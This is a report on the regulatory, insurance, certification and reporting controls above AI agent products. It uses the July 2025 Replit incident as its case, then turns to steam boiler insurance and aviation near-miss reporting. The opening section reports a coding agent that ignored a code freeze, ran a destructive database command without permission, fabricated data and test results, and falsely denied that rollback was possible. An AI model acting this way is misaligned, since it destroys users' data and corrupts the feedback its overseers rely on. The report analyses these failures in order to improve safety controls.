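# Missing regulatory, insurance and reporting controls above AI agent products

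## The Replit database deletion and the layers of control above an agent product

An AI agent product combines a language model with tools and other software and is sold to act on a user's behalf. A coding agent, for example, writes programs, runs them and changes the databases they use. When such a product destroys a customer's data, people usually examine the user, the agent's maker and the company that hosts the data. Other bodies also constrain those companies, or could. Legislatures and regulators can require incident reports, committees can write standards, certifiers can check products against them, and insurers can attach conditions to their cover. Such bodies have constrained the makers and owners of steam boilers since the nineteenth century, and those of aircraft and medical devices for decades, but their control over AI agents is recent and incomplete. This section starts with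 a database deletion at the software company Replit in July 2025, because the customer described it publicly as it happened.

### The deletion of July 2025

Replit, a California company, runs a website where people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. In this practice, called vibe coding, the user talks to an agent that settles most of the technical detail. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for the business-software industry, spent nine days that July building an app around a database of business contacts. According to The Stack, the agent used two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin posted about his progress on X. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* recounts that on 17 July he complained of fake data, fake reports and a false test result that concealed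 bugs in the app.

Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. Replit had no setting to enforce one, so he relied on written instructions. His standing instructions to the agent, kept in a file named replit.md, prohibited any change without explicit permission, and he wrote on SaaStr that he gave eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

On 18 July, the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the database. Screenshots of the agent's output, described in heise's *Artificial intelligence*, suggest that the database appeared empty to the agent, which then ran `npm run db:push` without asking. This command ordinarily alters a database's tables to match the program's code. Live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Replit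 at that time used one database for previewing, testing and live operation, so a command issued during development directly affected the live records. Lemkin later wrote that he had never imagined that development and live operation shared a database.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent falsely replied that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that every earlier version was gone. His posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, record both the reply and the discovery that rollback worked. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data by hand, while a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The means of recovery already existed. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, typically kept up to seven days of history for each one, and Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database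 changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

Why the agent ran the command remains uncertain. Its output included the statement that it had "panicked", and much of the press coverage repeated this as a cause. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) warns that such human-sounding statements can mislead, because a language model asked for an explanation produces a plausible one rather than a record of what happened. The same apology referred to the loss of months of work, although the app was nine days old. The sequence of events is also unclear. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, either the query was faulty or something had removed the records earlier, and screenshots are not enough to determine which. Lemkin did not publish his full prompts. Accounts also differ about some 4,000 fabricated user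 records. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) tentatively treats them as part of the deletion, as operations that masked it, but Lemkin had begun complaining about fake data a day earlier.

The Replit deletion seems to have done little harm. The Stack considered the incident overblown and "production" a grand word for a quickly made pet project. The data was real, but the app was a demonstration, and heise puts the loss at about 100 hours of work, which is TechTarget's figure for the whole project. However, similar accidents later happened with other hosts. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) discusses Replit alongside deletions at DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and at a company named PocketOS in April 2026. In each case, the agent's instructions failed to prevent the deletion, and the data survived because there was a copy the agent could not reach.

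Replit responded quickly. On 20 July Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and, NDTV reports, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit announced separate development and production databases on 21 July, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condense company blog posts. The separation was to start as a trial for new apps, with automatic migration of existing ones to follow. A post of 29 July described a rollback system that captures the whole state of a project. According to its 1 August release notes, Replit (2025) gave the agent access to the company's documentation and redesigned the database screen so that users could tell the two databases apart. The planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes without the agent making any, took longer but existed by 1 October, the date of an article about it that the journalist Sawers (2026) lists among his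 work.

Lemkin judged that separate databases would have prevented his loss entirely. He was less enthusiastic about the planning mode, because it gives the user a safe place to talk but does not enforce a freeze once the agent is building again. Separation is also not automatic for apps on Replit's older database infrastructure, where the user creates the production database through a setting when publishing.

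### Safety as a problem of control

All of those repairs concern the product. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an accident model that covers more than the product, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the standard account of it. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to enforce a constraint, which can happen while every part works as its makers intended, whereas older models treat it as a chain of events that begins when a part breaks.

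Leveson's example is a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below a certain level. The designers choose to cool it with a condenser, which creates a narrower constraint that water must flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. A mechanical interlock, a piece of software or an operator must then enforce that constraint. Leveson extends the scheme upward through managers, companies and governments, and calls the whole hierarchy the safety control structure. Each level constrains the one below it through control actions, such as an instruction, a budget or an inspection, and receives feedback about what is happening there.

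Control can fail at any level because nobody is responsible for a constraint, the commands are inadequate, the level below does not carry them out, or the feedback is missing or wrong. The Replit deletion involved all four failures. No part of the software kept the agent away from live records. The freeze was given in a form that could not constrain the agent, and the agent did not follow it. The false statement about rollback was bad feedback. Safety engineers know this kind of failure from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators relied on an indicator that showed the electrical signal to a valve instead of the valve's position. Lemkin similarly relied on the agent for information about a database it had just damaged.

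Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry has a legislature at the top. The second tier contains regulatory agencies, industry associations, user associations, unions, insurance companies and courts, and the company's management is below that. Regulations, standards, certification, penalties and case law pass down from the second tier, while accident reports, operating records and whistleblowers' disclosures go back up to it. For Replit in July 2025, the structure looks roughly like this, from the database upward.

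| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback available to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The database, through commands with access to live records | Query results |
| Lemkin | The agent, through prompts, the freeze and replit.md | The agent's own messages and the running app |
| Replit | The agent's permissions, the number of databases, backups | Questions on its user forum, Lemkin's posts |
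| Insurers, certifiers, standards bodies, regulators, courts | Replit, through conditions of cover, certificates, standards, rules and penalties | Press coverage, and audits of information security |
| Legislature | The bodies above Replit, through legislation | Press coverage, hearings, lobbying |

Anthropic and Neon are suppliers with their own control structures, so they belong at the side of the table. The fourth and fifth rows are the upper layers. Their middle column lists powers that bodies in those layers can hold, whether or not anyone used them on Replit.

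Analysts who apply these methods to AI have tended to stop below those rows. CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is Leveson's procedure for investigating an accident with STAMP. The investigator collects the facts of the loss and names the constraint that failed, draws the control structure, asks what each controller did and why, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, and writes recommendations. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), written for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, demonstrates the procedure on a hospital algorithm. The algorithm scored patients for a special care programme and automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile. Its developers had trained it to predict costs from insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients in the programme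 were sicker than white patients with the same score.

Walsh and Schulker find that doctors, administrators and engineers lacked the feedback to see how the model performed in use. But their control structure ends with the administrators and engineers. It includes no health regulator, accreditor or insurer as a controller, and none of the four recommendations gives such a body a role. CAST does not impose this limit, since Leveson's chapter on the method has a section on the higher levels of control. The omission is understandable in a short demonstration, but it leaves open whether anyone outside the hospital could have caught the problem.

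*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent at work inside a generic company that trains frontier models, and treats the company's edge as the system boundary. It reconstructs who controls what from published safety frameworks and enacted law, and finds four control actions with no named executor, including incident reporting. The paper notes that companies may have put someone in charge of incident reporting without disclosing it, but an outside controller would need to know who that is.

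### Reporting, certification, insurance and standards

Four of the upper layers matter most for agent products. Reporting is the natural place to start because it carries feedback upward and the other three layers depend on knowing what has gone wrong.

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell an authority about defined incidents within a set time. An authority with the power to require such reports could have made Replit explain how a command given in development reached live records, and could then have warned every other company whose agents touch live data. Which laws applied to Replit is a separate matter. To give such warnings, an authority needs reports of near misses (incidents that could have caused harm but did not) and precursors (earlier events with the same cause as a later accident) as well as completed disasters. Replit's users had already found the cause. In a forum thread,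 *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user with a live app asked how to keep its data safe while improving the app. Another user replied that Replit did not directly allow separate databases for development and production. The first user then reported that a new sign-up in the development version had appeared among the live records, which showed that both versions used the same database. The thread is undated, but it describes the platform as it was before the July change.

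Volunteers and researchers supply some of this feedback, without any legal power. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records the deletion as incident 1152, based on five published reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, including the Replit deletion. It exists because general AI incident databases do not consistently record agent-specific mechanisms, such as credentials and access to tools. Both sources depend on someone going public. Lemkin had an audience on X, but the forum user who noticed the stray sign-up did not make the news.

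Certification is a finding by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a written standard. A certifier could have withheld its certificate until Replit showed that an agent in development could not write to live data. To do so, the certifier would need to inspect the design, test it, and learn of later changes, which is demanding when a product changes weekly. In a post from before the accident, Replit described itself as fully compliant with SOC 2, an auditor's examination of how a service company protects its customers' information, and called its apps secure by default. The dangers listed in the post were mostly hostile, such as injected database commands and exposed passwords. Its advice on managing databases safely included letting the agent handle the connections. A certificate constrains only what its standard covers, and the post gives no sign that anyone had examined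 the agent itself as a source of danger.

An insurer requirement is a safety measure that an insurer demands before it grants, prices or renews cover. Replit's insurer could have asked for separate databases and for backups the agent couldn't reach, and charged more or declined cover if the company had neither. SaaStr's insurer could have asked for the same protections in the tools SaaStr used. Insurers learn mainly from claims, and they would learn little from this case because a customer who gets his data back and a refund has little to claim for. Even a claim may be hard to assess. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* treats the Replit deletion as a hypothetical claim and lists the evidence an insurer would want, including retained prompts, execution traces, database operations, the state of the rollback system and any human approvals. Public accounts indicate that some such records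 existed. Such records would also show whether the database was empty before the command ran.

Standards are written technical requirements that an industry or a standards body agrees on. They bind nobody until a certifier tests against them, an insurer or a customer writes them into a contract, or a court uses them as the measure of reasonable care. A standard for agent products could have listed separating the databases as a requirement for Replit to meet before selling the product. On the day of the deletion, Lemkin recalled that his chief technology officer had taught him around 2005, as rule number one, never to touch the production database. Human engineers knew this rule by custom, but the custom did not carry over into a product meant for people who are not engineers. Lemkin's account of the deletion called for shared security standards across the industry, similar to those of cloud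 providers. Writing such standards takes time and incident experience from many companies. Leveson remarks that standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind the technology. The version of Replit that Lemkin used was, by his estimate, nine months old.

That time lag supports a serious argument for leaving the matter to the company. Replit announced a fix three days after the deletion, faster than any legislature or standards committee could act. Leveson herself says that safety requires somebody to hold each responsibility, but not necessarily government regulation. She prefers company management to hold it, because management directly controls design, and says government should step in where companies are unwilling or unable. She adds that in periods of fast change, lower levels may have to supplement the controls from above.

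The argument is strong on how quickly a vendor can act, but weak on how many users its fix protects. Replit's fix protected its own customers but not users of other agents and hosts, and it came only after one customer had temporarily lost his data and complained to a large audience. It is unknown whether an outside body would have passed the lesson to DataTalks.Club or PocketOS in time. Earlier technologies offer a way to find out, because some of them acquired these layers of control one at a time.

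### Choosing and judging earlier cases

Most accidents that led to new rules are of little use for understanding agents. Four features make an earlier accident comparable. First, the automation acted faster than people could intervene, as the agent did when it executed a single command. Second, the loss was hard to reverse. Lemkin's was reversible, but he had to discover that against the agent's advice. Third, the user could not inspect the design, as Lemkin could not see that his test and live databases were the same. Fourth, somebody else knew of precursors, as the forum users did. Few cases have all four, but a case with only one can still be useful if that one was decisive. For example, a boiler contains no software, but its owner could not see the plate wearing thin.

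The questions for each case are which of the four layers existed on the day of the accident, which people added afterwards, what changed as a result, and how good the evidence is for that change. Dates matter because it is easy to credit an accident with a rule that already existed. Rules may also go unused for years, so the date an inspector, insurer or regulator began to act on them can matter more than the date they were enacted.

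Evidence that a control works is usually the weakest part of the case for it. Accidents may fall after a new law because the technology improved, or because the rate was already falling. A reporting duty can raise the number of recorded accidents while the actual number falls. A comparison between insured and uninsured firms, or between places with and without a rule, is better evidence than a before-and-after count, provided that careful firms weren't more likely to buy insurance in the first place. Sometimes the best available evidence is a single documented design change and the maker's stated reason for it.

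It is unclear whether the deletion caused Replit to separate its databases. Lemkin credits it with the change, and Masad announced the separate databases in a reply to him. But an undated Replit announcement, summarised by Plushcap, presents the separation alongside a security scan and a history of app versions, and features matching that description appear in release notes that Replit (2025) issued on 16 May, two months before the accident. Replit may already have been preparing the separation, in which case the deletion only hastened it.

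## Insurance inspection of steam boilers and electrical goods, 1838 to 1915

The main question about the first federal safety law in the United States is also whether it caused an improvement or arrived while one was already under way. Congress passed the law in 1838 because boilers on steamboats kept exploding. A boiler heats water in a closed vessel to make steam. It bursts when the pressure exceeds what the metal can bear, either because the pressure has risen too high or because heat, rust or poor workmanship has weakened the metal. Passengers could not judge any of this, and nobody had time to act once the metal gave way. Inspections required by law began first, on river steamboats. Insurers began inspecting factory boilers in 1866, and engineers published a national boiler code in 1915.

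### Steamboat inspection by law

According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and five other states followed before Congress acted, but each law applied only to travel within the state and had almost no effect.

In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. But the people who ran boilers learned little from this. The separate printing of the report ran to only 500 copies, and a government summary, printed in 10,000 copies, did not appear until 1849 (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers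 and the Federal Power Redux*).

The 1838 act followed the explosion of the Moselle near Cincinnati in April of that year, which killed 151 people. It required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year by an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. The U.S. Congress barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers from serving as an inspector, but it gave inspectors no criteria. The owner paid $5 for each inspection, and these fees were the inspector's only income. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest visual inspection was nearly useless without a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure above the working level to see whether it holds.

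The act also relied on the courts. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and it exposed crew members to manslaughter charges. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

Congress tried again in August 1852 with an act that created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service with nine supervising inspectors (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). The government paid the inspectors, who tested each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure and could order changes at any time. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat needed enough feed water and a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not tamper with it. A passenger steamer could not get its papers until its owner complied with these rules.

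Langlois and colleagues estimated traffic, explosions and deaths on the western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860. The table totals their annual figures for the years around the two acts. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

| Years | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
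| 1833–37 | 2.0 | 45 | 437 | 23 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 3.9 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1848–52 | 8.5 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 12.5 | 29 | 232 | 2 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 8.3 | 18 | 346 | 2 | 42 |

Langlois and colleagues tested whether the yearly explosion rate shifted when each act took effect, after accounting for the passage of time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They detected no effect from the 1838 act. The rate more than halved after 1838, but it had already been falling since the 1820s. The 1852 act coincided with a further sharp drop. When they tried false starting dates of 1848 and 1850, the drop disappeared, which is some evidence that the act itself mattered.

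They also identify improvements that had little to do with either act. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated. In the years before 1852, owners widely adopted the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water while the boat stood still. Clear glass water gauges became practical around the same time, and wrought iron replaced cast iron for the ends of boilers.

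To separate these causes, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend past 1852. Without the act, they projected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, and the actual figure was 2.2. By 1860 the projection had fallen to 3.7, against an actual 2.2. If the projection is right, the act gave travellers a level of safety some years before better equipment would probably have provided it.

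Explosions stayed rare in 1858–60, but each killed about 19 people on average, up from 8 in the five years before. In 1865, thirteen years after the second act, the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,800 people. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* calls it the worst boiler disaster in history.

### Insurance sold with inspection

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers in factories, in sawmills or on farms. Munich Re's history of a business it now owns describes factory owners who assumed that a boiler would explode some day and kill one or two workers.

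After a disastrous explosion in 1854, English manufacturers formed an association in Manchester to inspect boilers, but it did not insure them. In 1859 another company combined inspection with insurance, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re, Hartford's founders thought insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would also guarantee that the inspection was good.

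The 1838 act had lacked that guarantee. A steamboat inspector earned the same $5 whether or not the boiler exploded, and he risked losing the owner's goodwill if he found fault. Hartford's inspector worked for the company that would have to pay if a boiler it insured exploded.

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the company's fiftieth anniversary in 1916, gives an example of the early prices. A plant with two boilers might insure each for $750 and its machinery and buildings for $2,500, or $4,000 in all. It paid 1% a year, or $40, at a pressure of 80 pounds, and up to 1.5%, or $60, at higher pressures. Inspection was the company's largest expense, and by Fitch's time it took about half of premium income. He warned that a company that tried to save on inspection would lose proportionally more in claims.

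The early policies covered only property, but workers also benefited because insurers had to prevent explosions to save the buildings, and the same explosions could kill workers. By 1916 a single policy could also cover the owner's liability for deaths and injuries.

Hartford had 2,500 boilers under its care by April 1869, when Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported slight damage to one of them in a month. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors recorded 1,685,920 defects and classed about 11% of them as dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. These counts don't measure how many explosions the inspections prevented. Fitch does not say how many boilers the inspectors examined, so the counts also cannot show whether boilers were getting safer. He says that inspection made losses fall relative to premiums,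 but gives no figures.

Insurance also missed many of the worst risks. An article reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes counts 1,985 reported explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896, but 157 in cities and towns, which used far more steam power. Farms and sawmills often had a single small boiler. Fitch explains that scattered boilers each cost more to inspect, and that sawmills looked after theirs poorly. Legislators could have required inspection where insurers found it unprofitable, but they repeatedly rejected bills to require it because they feared hardship for the makers and buyers of portable boilers.

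Locomotive boilers were another gap, because railroads mostly did not insure them despite their very bad record. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, took control of their design, construction and inspection. Fitch reports that explosions had fallen noticeably in the latest year or two of statistics. That is a short period, but it suggests that a regulator could also do this work.

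### From Brockton to a national code

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and set the building on fire. Fitch reports 175 casualties, including 58 deaths, and about $250,000 in property losses. He lists the accident among the worst calamities in the history of boiler underwriting, which suggests that the boiler was insured. If so, the accident shows that an insurer's inspection, though it reduces the chance of an explosion, does not eliminate it.

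Massachusetts responded in 1907 by creating a Board of Boiler Rules to write uniform requirements for the state. Boiler users, manufacturers, insurers and operating engineers each had a seat. The rules drew on the insurers' experience and also applied to owners who had never bought a policy.

Other states and cities wrote their own rules, beginning with Ohio in 1911, so a manufacturer might have to build the same boiler differently for each market. That year, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to draft a common code. It published the first edition in 1915, dated 1914. The code set requirements for materials, plate thickness, joints, safety valves and permitted operating pressure. ASME was a private society and could not compel anyone to follow the code, but states and cities gave it legal force by adopting it. Inspectors could then test every boiler against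 the same text.

The code's effect on safety is hard to determine. By then, boilermakers had largely changed from wrought iron to steel and were using stronger riveted joints. Fitch noticed that electricity was also beginning to replace steam power in industry, and factories that bought power from a generating station did not run their own boilers. A drop in explosions could therefore be due to the code, the steel or the disappearance of small boilers. The steamboat figures are better evidence because they compare explosions with traffic.

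### The fire insurers' laboratory

Poor electrical wiring and badly made fittings started fires, and a buyer could not tell a safe switch from an unsafe one by looking at it. Fire insurers paid for the damage, so they had a reason to find out which products were safe.

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year he persuaded fire insurers in Chicago to pay for a small laboratory to test electrical materials. The laboratory became a company, Underwriters' Laboratories, in 1901, with backing from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association. Manufacturers submitted goods for testing, and the laboratory published lists of those that passed. By 1906 it was also putting labels on some products and sending inspectors to the factories that made them, because one good sample was little evidence of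 the quality of units made later.

Builders and shops had a reason to prefer listed goods, even though manufacturers did not legally need the mark, because an insurer's inspector who found unlisted fittings in a building could demand changes, raise the premium or refuse cover. Insurers, engineers and architects had agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897. Cities adopted it as law, and over the following decades their inspectors came to accept the laboratory's mark as proof that a product was fit to install. The testing that insurers had paid for to limit their own losses therefore also protected people without insurance.

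### How an insurer can regulate

*Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) recounts that judges and legal writers in the early nineteenth century suspected that insuring someone against the results of his own negligence would make him more careless. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people have less incentive to take care when somebody else bears the loss. Partly because of this suspicion, insurance against liability to other people did not reach the United States until the 1880s.

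Suppose a factory has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost $200,000. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $200,000, or $4,000 a year. A precaution that cut the chance to 0.5% would reduce the expected loss to $1,000, so it would be worth $3,000 a year. If it costs $1,800, an uninsured owner who would bear the whole loss should pay for it.

Now suppose the owner buys full insurance for a flat $4,000, leaving aside the insurer's expenses. The precaution still costs $1,800 but no longer saves the owner anything, so he drops it. The insurer would like to charge $1,000 to owners who take the precaution, but if it accepts their word, it will lose an average of $3,000 a year on every owner who lies. An insurer that can check for $500 a year can charge $1,500. The owner then pays $3,300, including the precaution, and saves $700. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than $1,200 a year.

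The same arithmetic explains the country boilers. If the possible loss is only $20,000, the precaution is worth $300 a year, less than the inspector's visit costs. The owner might still find a cheap precaution worthwhile, but the insurer cannot afford to check whether he has taken it.

Besides checking and pricing, insurers can refuse to insure, exclude some losses from cover, advise customers, write private safety codes, pay for research and lobby for stricter laws (Ben-Shahar and Logue, *Outsourcing regulation*, 2012). Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* sorts the methods into seven similar categories.

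Research is the least obvious of these, since one insurer's discovery can help its competitors. Insurers often solve this problem by sharing the cost, as the fire insurers did with their laboratory. A shorter version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, published by the Cato Institute, gives the modern example of American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that crashes new cars and publishes safety ratings. Ben-Shahar and Logue consider these ratings more thorough than the government's.

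### Whether insurance reduces accidents

Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that insurers can often regulate safety better than the government. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, while a government agency does not. Insurers also see many accidents, and they can offer customers a choice of precautions and prices, whereas a regulator would impose one rule on everybody.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that this seldom works. Their central objection is that insurers mostly restore precautions that insurance itself discouraged. In the example above, the discount persuades the owner to take a precaution he would have taken without insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out some of the other points on which the two sides disagree.

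| Point of disagreement | Ben-Shahar and Logue | Abraham and Schwarcz |
|---|---|---|
| The right comparison | Insurers against government agencies and courts | Businesses with insurance against the same businesses without it |
| Deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays | A tool that insurers use to encourage care | A part of the risk left uninsured, so the insurer deserves no credit |
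| Competition between insurers | Rewards an insurer that finds a cheap precaution and lowers its price | Lets rivals take the customers whom an insurer has paid to make safer |
| How often insurers reduce harm | In many fields, including workplaces, homes, cars and pollution | Seldom, although specialised insurers can do well |

Some of the best evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's view concerns underground fuel tanks. A change in the law made some owners buy private insurance priced by risk instead of relying on a government fund to pay for cleaning up leaks. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that accidents then fell by more than 20%, and that Michigan avoided an estimated 3,000 leaks over eight years. This is a strong result, but it does not answer the main objection, because the government fund was itself a form of insurance that did not charge careless owners more. The study shows that insurance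 with risk-based prices is safer than insurance without them, but not that either is safer than no insurance.

A better answer to Abraham and Schwarcz is that many uninsured businesses are not careful to begin with. Suppose the factory owner has only $50,000 and the accident would injure his neighbours. He can lose no more than he has, so the precaution is worth only $750 a year to him (0.015 × $50,000), and he will not spend $1,800 on it. Lawyers call such a business judgment-proof, and the steamboat owners whom nobody bothered to sue were in this position. An insurer liable for the full $200,000 would again value the precaution at $3,000. But an owner with $50,000 has little reason to buy that much cover, so a law or a customer usually has to require it.

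Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, builds his account around such cases. He thinks insurance can reduce harm where businesses are already too careless and the insurer can do enough to outweigh moral hazard. The evidence he cites from pollution insurance fits this view. Cover for frequent small spills sometimes made firms more careless, whereas cover for catastrophic spills and leaks seems to have made them safer. Also, only large policies justify the cost of an individual inspection.

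An insurer's incentives also depend on the type of loss it covers. An insurer that covers a building saves money only if the building survives, but one that covers liability can also save money by helping its customer avoid blame, for instance by keeping damaging findings out of the record. Trout regards this as the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. Clear rules about who must pay make this tactic less profitable. The early boiler policies avoided the problem because they covered only the owner's property.

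Hartford also had the advantages of specialising in one kind of machine and, for its first seventeen years, having no American competitor that could take over customers whose boilers it had improved. Abraham and Schwarcz could accept boiler insurance as one of their exceptions. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that although each insurer wants its own customers to be safer, insurers as a group depend on risk continuing to exist. Other scholars dispute that insurers act on this interest, and the fire insurers' laboratory is a good example in their favour.

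Boilers also changed slowly. The basic design of the western steamboat engine was complete by the end of the 1830s, so an inspector could apply what he learned from one boiler to the next, and a plate that was sound in spring would usually still be sound in summer. Trout notes that insurers find it harder to choose worthwhile precautions when a technology changes quickly. An insurer of coding agents would face this difficulty because the maker can change the product many times between annual renewals.

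## Reporting of near misses in aviation and nuclear power, 1974 to 1989

In two American accidents of the 1970s, an air crash and a nuclear meltdown, much of the danger lay in how trained people understood an instruction or an instrument. A boiler inspector could find a thin plate before it burst, but inspecting the aircraft or the reactor would not have revealed this danger. In each industry, someone had already recorded a near miss of the same kind, but the people who later had the accident did not learn of it in time.

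### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, high crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 nautical miles from Dulles, at 7,000 feet, but did not give a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. About six minutes later the aircraft hit Mount Weather, 25 miles from Dulles, and all 92 people aboard died.

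The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents but does not regulate airlines, found in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) that the pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other. The controller regarded the flight as navigating for itself and therefore responsible for avoiding hills. The crew believed that a controller would not clear them until their descent path was free of obstructions. The overhead view on their chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for the area west of the mountain, but the side view, which began only six miles from the airport, gave 1,800 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent and decided that it did not apply to him. The first ground warning sounded seven seconds before impact.

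About six weeks before the crash of TWA Flight 514, another crew made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The airline was United, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. In January 1974 United had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. After landing, the crew reread the chart, realised how low they had been, and reported it through the programme.

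After receiving the report, United contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower. Its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and usually watch the flight on radar. United also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. It therefore decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice, which TWA's crews did not get, warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

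Aviation already had strong regulatory and insurance controls. The FAA had certified the aircraft and its crew, and both met its standards. Pilots had to report faulty navigation equipment, but the FAA had no formal way for them to report an unsafe procedure near an airport. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet because they feared punishment. Airlines carried insurance, but near misses don't lead to claims.

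Both the Air Force and TWA had told the FAA, though, that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB lists the FAA's failure to act on this over several years as a contributing cause. This is a guess, but a report from a crew that had nearly hit the mountain might have been harder to ignore than a complaint about wording.

Afterwards the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are approaching the ground, told controllers to give minimum altitudes with such clearances, and added an altitude alarm to their radar. The FAA considers the warning device the most important of these changes. The changes dealt with the known danger of flying into hills, while a reporting system was meant to find dangers the authorities had not yet noticed.

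### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA's first attempt, in May 1975, was its own programme, which offered reporters a limited waiver of punishment. Pilots and others did not trust it because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences, and they doubted that it would keep reporting separate from enforcement. Reynard, the programme's director, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA then turned to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

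Anyone in aviation can report. In the version Reynard describes, a lawyer read each report first. The promise of confidentiality did not cover crimes or accidents, so reports of crimes went to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents went to the NTSB, with names attached. Analysts who knew the reporter's line of work read the rest and sometimes telephoned for more detail. They then detached the date-stamped strip with the reporter's name and posted it back to the reporter. They also removed the names of other people, companies and aircraft. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts now screen each report within five working days, and staff eventually destroy the original.

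The FAA promises not to use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish the person who sent it. It also promises not to impose a fine or suspension if it learns of the violation in another way, provided that the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and that the person has no other violation in the past five years. The person must also prove that he sent the report within ten days, which he can do with the returned strip. The FAA can still record that he broke the rule.

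The FAA narrowed this second promise in July 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters needed it at all. Reynard thinks the original version would eventually have ended the programme, because the public also expected the FAA to enforce its rules. He believes a reporting system could start without a waiver of penalties, but not without a promise not to use the report itself in enforcement.

When a report describes a hazard, ASRS alerts an organisation that can do something about it, but ASRS cannot order a repair. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports, issued 130 alert bulletins and got responses to 108 of the bulletins, according to the abstract of *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By the early 2000s it received about 38,000 reports a year, according to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. In 2023 it received 106,087. NASA's *50 Years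 of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts.

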